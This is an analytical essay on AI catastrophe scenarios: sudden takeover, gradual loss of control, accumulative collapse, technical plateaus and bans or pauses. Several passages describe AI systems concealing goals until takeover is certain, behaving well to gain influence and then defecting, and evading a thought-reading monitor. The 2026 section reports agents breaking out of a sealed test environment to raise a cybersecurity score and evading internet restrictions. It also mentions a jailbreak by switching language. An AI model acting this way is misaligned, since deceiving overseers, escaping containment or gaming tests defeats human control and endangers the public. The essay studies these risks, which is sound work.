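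The machine-breakers are a weak precedent for this objection because, as Jedlička concedes, their revolts often had little lasting direct effect. Kulveit and colleagues do briefly consider revolt, and expect automated security forces to contain it. A country that kept people in charge while others did not would preserve an alternative, but perhaps not for long if it fell behind economically and militarily. Still, Jedlička is right that loss of control doesn't follow automatically once AI can do people's jobs. Competition also has to overcome organised resistance before the resisters win laws or treaties that change what competition rewards.

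How the change becomes irreversible is a separate question. In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". He gave two reasons why people could not later take the work back: they would have no other way to get it done, and the system they had created would be powerful enough to stop them. The first reason applies even if every AI system is perfectly obedient, but the second requires AI that resists, so it depends on the same motive as the takeover story.

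### Decisive and accumulative risk

Some authors treat gradual loss of control and accumulative risk as the same thing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "gradual or accumulative" loss of control as smaller disruptions that build up and weaken society until a critical event causes catastrophe. In its worked example, AI displaces workers until they can't afford to live. That is a different process and needs no critical event.

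The term "accumulative" comes from Kasirzadeh, who contrasts it with "decisive" risk. In a decisive catastrophe, superintelligence abruptly causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The damage starts from a single system, spreads almost everywhere because that system can reach almost everything, and speeds up because each gain in resources makes the next one easier. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each do limited damage in their own part of society. Damage in one part compounds damage in another until society can no longer correct itself, and a further shock then causes a permanent collapse.

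Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Household devices are full of security holes, states watch everyone, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments can't restore order because years of disinformation have left people unwilling to believe them, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

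Accumulative risk requires much less capable AI than gradual disempowerment does. Propaganda, hacking and unstable trading programs can all do harm even if AI can't run a ministry or replace a workforce. People can remain indispensable until the collapse, which is one reason the risk could persist even if AI stopped improving. The 2040 story does include some details that would require more capable AI, such as the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and AI systems that handle their own maintenance. These make the collapse worse, but Kasirzadeh's general hypothesis doesn't depend on them.

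It is harder to show that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, but she argues that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is weak evidence that the damage would last, because most economies and supply chains recovered.

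Jedlička's complaint that resistance is left out also applies to Kasirzadeh, though less fully than he suggests. Her sketch of risk rising over time zigzags to allow for partial recoveries, and she describes citizens resisting surveillance. But in her account, governments respond with more surveillance, so the resistance weakens democracy.

Accumulative risk requires neither AI that seeks power nor AI that can replace people, so a world that avoided both sudden takeover and gradual loss of control could still face it.

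### Slow progress with a sudden end

In the two-case argument, sudden takeover goes with fast takeoff and gradual loss of control goes with slow takeoff. But Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes slow progress that could end in either outcome.

The first half of the essay starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. A system can learn by trial and error what will persuade Bob to vote for Alice. Learning to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. As AI improves, society gets better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime, and better at making people rich on paper than at giving them real control over resources. Investors still own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking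 they are affecting the world. This is also a reason to doubt that people could keep their power by owning the machines.

For a while, people correct the measures when they go wrong. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for people to work out, so people need AI for that as well. There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong. Some states may slow AI development, but Christiano expects them to fall behind.

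The essay's second half adds a motive, the desire for influence. Training keeps whichever systems perform well, and a system that wants influence has good reason to perform well because doing so gains it more. Good behaviour in training therefore doesn't show that a system has good goals. Such systems might spend years making themselves useful while society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few failures, and systems that had behaved well to gain influence no longer have a reason to do so. The failures spread, and people lose control permanently.

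In a gradual loss of control, the opportunity comes from people's dependence on AI and requires no leap in what AI can do. Catching small failures early might even make things worse, because people would then never see a medium-sized failure that frightened them into acting. Control could also end quietly, with a military leader giving an order and finding that nobody carries it out. Christiano wrote that he would be scared even if there were several years to prepare, so his "slow" progress need not last the decades that Bostrom's definition requires. He thought essentially the same problems would arise in a fast enough takeoff, but inside a single AI laboratory.

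In Yudkowsky's 2021 account, concealment gives an AI system its opportunity to take over. A system that already has a 90% chance of defeating humanity does better to wait if waiting will raise the chance to 99%, and better still to wait for 99.9999%. It loses very little by waiting, mainly some distant galaxies that the expansion of the universe carries out of reach. It acts only when a further gain in certainty is worth less than those galaxies, and in his example everyone then dies within the same second. Until then, people see nothing happening. The system would act earlier if it expected its makers to erase it or a rival superintelligence to appear.

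Yudkowsky also thought it more likely than not that an AI system would plot openly for a time before realising that people were drawing conclusions from its behaviour. This would be a real chance to stop it, but he expected its makers to see the open plotting end and conclude that they had fixed the problem.

The remaining combination is a jump in AI abilities followed by a more gradual loss of control. The nearest published example is probably Critch's "flash economy" story, in which each superintelligent system runs an industry. In the first year people enjoy free housing and food. By the second they depend on the machine economy completely, and states that try to slow it down fall behind. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then slowly run out, because the machines don't need them. In a milder version, superintelligence might develop in a week and obey its owners, while firms and ministries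 take twenty years to hand their work over to it.

In the table, "fast" means AI abilities jump well ahead of their earlier trend, and "slow" means they rise without such a jump.

| | Sudden takeover | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | One system improves itself within days and seizes power | The flash economy, or an obedient superintelligence that institutions adopt over decades |
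| Slow | Christiano's spreading failures, or Yudkowsky's patient AI | Kulveit and colleagues' disempowerment, or the first half of Christiano's essay |

Premise 3 of the two-case argument, that a slow takeoff leads to gradual loss of control in particular, is wrong because none of the four cells is empty. One could repair it by replacing it with the claim that a slow takeoff leads to one catastrophe or the other. Showing that a future is slow does not rule out a takeover, so each omitted future has to be checked against both lists of requirements.

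### Does a takeover need a sharp jump?

Collier would object to the table's lower-left cell, at least if anyone claimed that a slow takeoff made takeover certain. She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares must assume a radical break between the dangerous system and its predecessors, because having only one attempt is fatal only if people can't learn from weaker systems first. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but that it has spent plenty of time there.

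In the comments on Harms's essay *Contra Collier on IABIED*, some readers argued that safeguards can fail suddenly even when abilities rise smoothly. One quoted an example from the book *IABIED*. In late 2022 companies trained chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. Another commenter imagined a humourless overseer who reads all of an AI system's thoughts. If the system learns sarcasm, the overseer may still read every word but miss the new meaning. The essay itself suggests a further reason why evidence from weaker systems could mislead people. A system that could not succeed in taking over has little reason to scheme, so the first one that could succeed might also be the first to scheme seriously. Harms says he is not sure that this will happen.

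Collier answered that supervision has also often worked, so its past failures justify caution but don't prove that it must fail. She also doubted that intelligence alone would supply the means. Biologists she consulted were very sceptical that AI could do the bioengineering in such stories without many rounds of slow laboratory work. She would have accepted a book claiming that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high.

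Her argument shows that takeover isn't certain, but not that it requires a sharp jump. A jump is one way for AI to get an opportunity to take over, and the dependence Christiano describes and the concealment Yudkowsky describes are others. Both can take time, though, and meanwhile people may catch a system plotting or decide to keep manual controls, so takeover is less likely without a jump, all else being equal.

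### Catastrophes outside both stories

A future can avoid both sudden takeover and gradual loss of control and still be terrible. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett ran the survey of researchers that Clarke and Martin cited. Respondents gave war and misuse an average probability of about 26%, supposing that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The survey counted war and misuse separately from takeover by AI.

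In misuse, AI follows the instructions of a user who wants to do harm. The AI doesn't need a motive of its own, and its abilities can be narrow. Kasirzadeh cites work published in 2022 in which the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals examined whether AI for drug discovery could help create toxic compounds resembling the nerve agent VX.

States might also go to war using AI weapons, or because of what they expect AI to do. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by people anticipating superintelligence, whether or not it ever arrives. He compares such effects to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe the bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, a government that believed its rival was about to build unbeatable AI might attack first, even if the rival's project would have failed.

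Finally, a small group of people could use AI to seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and obedient AI would remove that need. This differs from a takeover by AI because the AI has no goals opposed to those of the people who control it, and it need not involve AI gradually replacing people across the economy. Research that makes AI more obedient would not prevent such a seizure of power and could make it easier.

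## Technical plateaus

In a technical plateau, AI abilities stop rising because of scientific or engineering limits. Researchers may still have all the money, chips and permission they want, but each new system is about as capable as the one before.

Plateaus can otherwise differ widely. Abilities might stop at the level of an assistant whose work people have to check, a good human professional, or something well above the best professionals. They might stay there for five years or for five thousand. Meanwhile, firms and governments might keep finding new uses for AI or lose interest. Whether a plateau is safe depends on its level, its length and whether use keeps spreading.

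All of these plateaus fall outside "fast or slow" on Bostrom's scale, because takeoff either never begins or is never completed. Even AI that outdid every living scientist could stop short of strong superintelligence. By Christiano's economic test, though, a plateau that high might count as a slow takeoff. Companies could keep copying the AI after it stopped improving, and keep building machines for it to operate, so that world output doubled in four years and later in one.

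The length of a plateau matters because a short one only postpones takeoff. In the early years of a plateau, people couldn't tell whether it was a pause or a permanent limit, since both would look like a run of disappointing models.

### Why abilities might stop rising

AI companies have relied heavily on scaling, which means training models with more parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned) on more data with more computing power. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, reports that the number of parameters in leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2010, training data 2.6-fold, and training compute more than fourfold. Researchers found that performance improves predictably as these inputs grow, and they call these patterns scaling laws.

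Returns can diminish even when a scaling law holds perfectly. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power removes a tenth of a model's remaining errors. The first increase reduces 100 errors to 90, and the second reduces them to 81. Halving the original 100 requires nearly a four-million-fold increase, or about eleven years if computing power grows fourfold a year. Progress on such a curve looks steady only while computing power grows exponentially.

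Scaling laws might also stop holding, or they might hold without making models more useful. Hobbs and colleagues point out that theory only partly explains why the laws have been so reliable, and doesn't guarantee that further scaling will bring practical improvements. Models could keep making fewer errors while the errors they stop making are ones that nobody cared about.

Another possible limit is data. If the data needed to train a model grows 2.6-fold a year, a model trained five years from now will need about 120 times as much as one trained today, and people will not write that much more text. Models can produce text for other models to learn from, but *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical analysis by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne of how humanity might survive AI, reports the worry that models will fail to learn from it. The shortage should hurt least in programming and mathematics,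 where a computer can check answers. A model can therefore practise by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever worked.

The current methods may also be the wrong ones. Some experts think that AI systems work mainly by memorising examples and filling in the gaps between them, and that their vast knowledge hides weak reasoning. If so, their abilities would reach a ceiling, and further progress would require methods that reason more flexibly from less data. Hobbs and colleagues say this view is disputed and cite evidence that advanced models do perform key elements of reasoning. They also say that AI lags behind people at continual learning. A new employee learns an office's habits within weeks, whereas a typical model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. Generalising to unfamiliar problems is another weakness. Cappelen and colleagues mention Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist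 and critic of large language models, as a prominent defender of the view that scaling will not produce planning and that human-level AI needs a new kind of design.

Limits on scaling reinforcement learning could also slow progress without stopping it. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute. A company that gives 1% of its computing power to reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold by moving computers from other work. After that, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total.

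None of these mechanisms clearly produces a permanent plateau. A missing idea only delays progress, unless nobody ever has it. Cappelen and colleagues, who are concerned with the next few thousand years, reply that arguments about data and new designs may be better evidence about the coming decades than about millennia. They add that roughly human-level AI could help improve AI and might itself find the missing idea.

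A permanent limit would need a deeper reason, such as superintelligence being impossible or even incoherent. Intelligence includes learning, planning, language and creativity, and these may not add up to a single quantity that a machine could have more of than a person. Bostrom responds by imagining a mind that has ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster. The objection also does little to weaken either catastrophe story, because an AI system that beat people at hacking, persuasion and logistics would be dangerous even if nobody could say that it was more intelligent overall.

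### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues drew on interviews, published research and past trends to describe four ways AI might develop by 2030. They used evidence up to October 2025.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Many tasks that take people hours, with unreliable results | Write detailed prompts, supply context, review the work |
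| Progress Slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Define the tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress Continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Give high-level directions and set limits |
| Progress Accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, towards broad goals | Collaborate where necessary |

Only the "Progress Stalls" scenario is a plateau. In it, the most advanced systems stay roughly where they were in 2025, while companies keep building applications and use keeps spreading. Since a better application can get more out of the same model, people might see AI improving for years after the models themselves stopped improving.

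The OECD paper judges all four scenarios plausible because the evidence was insufficient to rule any of them out, but it assigns them no probabilities. The experts its team consulted broadly agreed that all four were plausible, though they had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress. The scenarios stop at 2030, so "Progress Stalls" could describe either a stall that ended in 2031 or a permanent one.

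### Task lengths at the end of 2026

A year of further evidence bears on that judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by their "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, most of which involve software, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

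The 3.6-month doubling time is much shorter than the one in METR's original data, which was about seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, January 2026). Task length grows tenfold in a year at the new rate, compared with a little over threefold at the old one. The slowdown predicted in the forum post had not appeared in these figures by November 2026, although the forecast has another year to run.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, or between nine and ten months at 3.6 months each. If the trend held, models would succeed at half of month-long software tasks by the autumn of 2027. In the OECD paper, AI does month-long tasks in 2030, and only if rapid progress continues.

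The comparison is not quite fair, because METR's figure is for 50% success, while the OECD's chart of its scenarios uses 80%, which models reach only on shorter tasks. If the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are a tenth as long as those it completes half the time, making up the difference would take another 3.3 doublings, or one more year, which moves the date to autumn 2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, the date would be spring 2030. On these assumptions, the "Progress Continues" scenario requires only a return to the 2019–2025 pace, at least for software.

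Comparing METR's figures with earlier ones can mislead because METR changed the tasks in between, adding much longer ones. The British government's scenarios put the length of task that AI completes half the time at 12 hours in February 2026. An increase from 12 to 27 hours in nine months would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months, but the two numbers are based on different sets of tasks.

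In software, AI has not stalled at its 2025 level. A length of 27 hours is more than three working days, which is already within the 2030 range in "Progress Slows". A plateau could still begin next year, but at a higher level than the OECD described.

Returns also show little sign of weakening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up the company's research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the conclusions. METR estimated that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably explained most of the speed-up. It saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning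 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

However, a rising trend is weak evidence about a ceiling. Many quantities follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. On a logistic curve, the standard version, proportional growth at a tenth of the final level is still nine-tenths as fast as at the start, and noisy data would hide the difference. With an initial doubling time of 3.6 months, the curve would pass half its final level less than a year later. The measurements of November 2026 could therefore look much the same even if a plateau were close. If 27 hours were a tenth of the ceiling, abilities would level off at about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. AI would stay near its present level only if progress stopped suddenly, without levelling off first.

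### Evidence from ordinary work

Some doubts about METR's trend concern what it measures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation to September 2026 gives a task length of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% reliability, and 177 times the length at Google. Those ratios imply real tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam concludes that well-known forecasts greatly overestimate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

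In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its coding agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by only 11 percentage points, and with such a gradual decline, the rate reaches 80% only on very short tasks. The same systems can therefore complete tasks of about two hours about half the time, but can reliably complete only tasks of about 12 minutes.

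But the same figures are evidence against a plateau. In March the agents had completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones, so the success rate doubled in one group and nearly tripled in the other within seven months. Naam's comparison gives good reason to think that AI is less useful at work than METR's tests suggest, and that reliable performance is improving more slowly, but it does not show that improvement has stopped.

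A plateau is easier to imagine in work that nobody can check automatically. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from the research group Epoch AI, found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two tests of judgement in METR's update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

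But judgement is improving too. The newest models are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so researchers might not recognise a plateau in judgement even if it had already begun.

### Low plateaus and high plateaus

If AI capabilities stayed at a low plateau, neither catastrophe story would come true. The assistant in "Progress Stalls" needs detailed prompts and makes mistakes that people have to catch. Whatever its goals, it lacks the means to overpower institutions that resist it. It also cannot replace the people those institutions depend on, so firms that dismissed everyone would lose to firms that kept their staff. Both conclusions hold even if every office in the world uses the assistant, as long as its abilities and the applications built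 around it stay within those limits.

If progress had stopped in November 2026, the result would probably have been a plateau of this kind, though a less comfortable one. Models could do days of software work, but they fell short of ordinary employees at Epoch's tasks and needed people's judgement. It is uncertain how much more companies could do with the same models after twenty years of better software and more checking, but they might replace many more people than they do now, even if the models never improved.

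A plateau at a high level of capability may not escape either takeoff story. Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI could threaten humanity without superintelligence, because there could be a very large number of human-level systems, which they call supernumerosity. They imagine millions of such systems controlling weapons and large parts of the economy. Strategic competition between these systems and people could then destroy humanity. No single system would be cleverer than a capable general, but together they might have the means to take over, and people's dependence on them would give them the opportunity.

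A plateau improves people's chances against a takeover. People fear a takeover partly because each system will be more capable than the ones its overseers have learned to supervise, so their experience with weaker AI will mislead them. On a plateau, a laboratory could study the same sort of system for fifty years, learn how it fails and train inspectors to recognize its tricks. The systems could still mislead the inspectors by behaving well to gain influence, as in Christiano's account, but they would no longer be getting better at deception while the inspectors learned.

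A plateau in AI's abilities offers much less protection against gradual loss of control. Once AI can do most of the work that keeps people indispensable, competition can push firms, armies and ministries to adopt it even if it stops improving. A long plateau at that level would give slow institutions time to finish replacing people, though it would also give people time to organise against it. A plateau below that level becomes safer the longer it lasts.

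### Accumulative risk on a plateau

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, denies that the danger would end if AI's abilities stayed limited. She was responding to *AI Survival Stories*, which describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles may prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, or a ban may do so. If neither does, powerful AI may have goals that lead it to spare people, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy them. The paper treats any one of these as enough, so a technical plateau would make the other three unnecessary.

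Vredenburgh objects that this works only for decisive risk. Accumulative risk, which she also calls aggregative, comes from the widespread and interconnected use of AI, and a limit on AI's abilities does not limit its use. She models this risk on a financial crisis, in which no bank has to be strong enough to manipulate the world economy. After decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so early failures did not prompt stricter rules. The system kept absorbing shocks until reserves were low enough for one shock to bring it down.

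The comparison fits a plateau well, since most of Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario needs only modestly capable AI. Vredenburgh also doubts that a warning accident would rescue a society that was growing fragile in this way, since the society may withstand every accident until it reaches the tipping point. She suggests something like the stress tests that central banks use to estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. A plateau ought to make such tests easier, because the technology would stay the same from one test to the next.

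Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that their scheme can accommodate accumulative risk because it covers such a long period. They imagine AI systems of relatively low power that take centuries to wipe humanity out. In their original paper, a technical plateau means that researchers never work out how to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence. The world they imagine doesn't fit that definition, because its AI is powerful enough to cause extinction, even if it takes centuries.

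The reply is consistent, but if "technical plateau" means that AI never becomes able to destroy humanity, then AI does not destroy humanity on a technical plateau by definition. The definition still suits the purpose of Cappelen and colleagues, who built the scheme to divide the chance of survival into parts and estimate each part. They describe their categories as a useful way of dividing up the future and expect others to refine them. But anyone estimating the probability of a technical plateau must now consider every slow way in which weak AI might ruin a society, as well as the limits of scaling and data.

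Measurements of ability therefore cannot show that a plateau of this kind has arrived. If abilities stopped rising in 2028 and METR's curve stayed flat for a century, most people would call that a plateau. Under the definition in *AI Survival Stories*, whether it was one would still be an open question, and the answer might depend on whether a collapse occurred in 2300. An argument that uses flat curves as evidence of a plateau and then relies on this definition to argue for safety uses "plateau" in two senses.

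The definition is also awkward because whether AI is "powerful enough" to destroy a society depends partly on the society. The same trading programs and fake videos might be a nuisance in a country with sound banks and trusted newspapers but destroy a country without them. Two worlds with identical AI and identical scientific limits on it could therefore differ in whether they had reached a technical plateau. Cappelen and colleagues notice a similar problem with misuse. They say that if fairly weak AI gave already very powerful terrorists a small but decisive advantage, one could describe the terrorists, not AI, as the cause of humanity's destruction.

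Defining a plateau by its level, its length and how widely AI is used avoids these results, because all three can be observed without knowing the eventual outcome. Vredenburgh is right under that definition. A low, lasting plateau avoids sudden takeover and gradual loss of control, but it can still end in an accumulative collapse if people keep adding fragile AI to the systems they depend on.

Even under the definition that Cappelen and colleagues use, a technical plateau could still fit one of the two takeoff stories. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. They exclude what they call mere loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power over humanity but allow people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. AI that could take political power but could not cause any of the listed failures would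 therefore still be on the technical plateau. Perhaps no such AI is possible, since systems that ran every government could presumably do worse if they chose. But people who had lost all political influence would have suffered a gradual loss of control, even if they kept much of their private freedom.

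## Progress halted by bans, pauses or shortages

In a halt, more capable AI is possible but nobody builds it. The halt lasts only as long as the ban, pause or shortage that caused it, so a new government or a recovery in the stock market could end it. This distinguishes it from a technical plateau, which lasts as long as the scientific limit behind it, whatever people want.

Some cases are hard to classify as either a halt or a technical plateau. Cappelen and colleagues imagine AI research struggling because of poor funding and researchers' attitudes, and they let readers decide whether that is a technical plateau. A simple test is to call a case a halt if restoring the money or repealing a law would restart progress.

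### What a lasting ban would require

Cappelen and colleagues use the term "cultural plateau" for a future in which humanity bans research that makes AI more capable, and so never builds AI powerful enough to destroy it. The ban has to last, so nobody can have a strong reason to break it.

The mildest of three possible bans would allow roughly today's systems and forbid anything more powerful, but the line would be fuzzy, and a company could gradually cross it through small improvements. A stricter ban would outlaw machine learning, and the strictest would outlaw programming languages. These stricter rules would be clearer but would forbid more ordinary activity. Governments might enforce a ban by treaty, as they do with chemical weapons, or a taboo might develop like the one against human cloning. Governments could also control the specialised chips that large models need, which are scarce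 and extremely difficult to make.

One obstacle to any such ban is that people would first have to agree that AI threatens humanity's existence. Cappelen and colleagues quote a 2024 interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said that industries had deferred to the state in the world wars because everyone could see the emergency. "Right now, we don't have an emergency," he said. Another obstacle is that many people have reasons to keep developing AI. Companies profit from it, governments want its benefits, and many engineers enjoy building it. These incentives grow as people come to rely on AI at work and at home.

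The third obstacle is that AI development is a race, so people may carry on even if they would all prefer to stop. Suppose two companies each gain 15 units by racing, each company that races adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and each would count a catastrophe as a loss of 100 units. Racing gains a company 15 and raises its expected loss by 10, so it is 5 better off racing whatever its rival does. But if both race, each gains 15 and its expected loss rises by 20, which leaves both 5 worse off than if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and journalists have applied the term to AI companies, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

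Whether the companies face this dilemma depends on the size of the risk. If each company in the race added 20 points of risk instead of 10, racing would leave it 5 points worse off whatever its rival did, so each would have reason to stop on its own.

### Accidents and unemployment as causes of a ban

Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways people might overcome these obstacles. People might decide to stop after careful thought, much as humanity ended chattel slavery. AI systems might persuade people to stop, perhaps because the systems did not want to become more capable. Or an accident might frighten governments into agreement.

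An accident would lead to a ban only if it were large enough to alarm people, but larger accidents are less likely, and the largest would kill everyone who could pass a law. AI would also have to be the obvious cause, and the problem would have to be hard to fix. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and no country has banned them. Cappelen and colleagues therefore want safety advocates to be ready to push for a ban after an accident. They add that preventing an accident can also prevent the ban that might have followed. In their example, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody sees any need for a ban, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040.

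In *Automation and its Discontents*, the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) doubt that an accident would ever lead to a ban. Companies could dismiss a small one as a glitch, and a dangerous system might behave well until it was too strong to stop. They would rather use anger over lost jobs to win support for a ban. Mass unemployment is hard to explain away as a technical fault, and it could unite trade unions with small businesses that have never taken an interest in AI safety.

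The job losses would have to come quickly. If they came slowly, new kinds of work would appear, governments could calm discontent with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred accept the awkward implication that people who want a ban might have to let automation speed up first, or even encourage it. They also warn that unemployed experts might then turn to terrorism, and that angry voters might elect authoritarian leaders who would never sign a treaty.

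In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, and that it has usually caused delays instead. They mention that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law that grew out of worries about automation. They also argue that unrest does not cross borders. Discontented American workers have little influence on Chinese policy, and a country that kept developing AI while others stopped could expect much faster economic growth. They add that rapid automation makes AI harder to remove, because by the time workers are angry enough to demand a ban, their employers may be unable to manage without it.

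Sterri and Skjelbred expect workers in different countries to organise together, especially if unemployment rises everywhere at once. But even a worldwide labour movement would have to win a ban in every country with advanced AI and keep it in place. Their proposal is more convincing as a way to get a pause, which they also count as a ban, because a pause could give researchers time to make AI safer.

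### Pauses and proposals in 2026

An incident in July 2026 resembled the accident that Cappelen and colleagues describe. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. AI was the obvious cause, but the damage was small.

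A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying that the world may need to slow AI down "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

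OpenAI then paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as concerns the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming model Astra might cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's safety rules. On 20 September an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. It lifted the pause on 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

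These pauses were real but limited in scope. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and OpenAI's public services kept running throughout the September pause. OpenAI closed the gap with two new layers of blocking and planned a fresh training run with more safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues feared this response, in which people repair the fault that caused the accident and carry on. By mid-November OpenAI had released a new version of Astra.

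In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over computers across the whole internet. He proposed a slowdown, but not a halt to training or technical progress.

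In November, Anthropic CEO Amodei outlined a law to put a "speed limit" on AI. Its most direct limit is a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve future models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

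If a company produces a stronger model every six months, a 14-day wait covers about a thirteenth of the time between models, and a 90-day wait covers about half. Research would continue during the wait with the older model's help, so even 90 days would slow progress without stopping it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calculated that if humanity loses control six generations of models from now, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay this by 6 × 14 = 84 days at most, since the figure assumes no progress during the waits. Häggström compared the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

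Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He and Häggström therefore disagree mainly about the size of the risk, which, in the two-company calculation, determines whether it makes sense for one company to stop alone.

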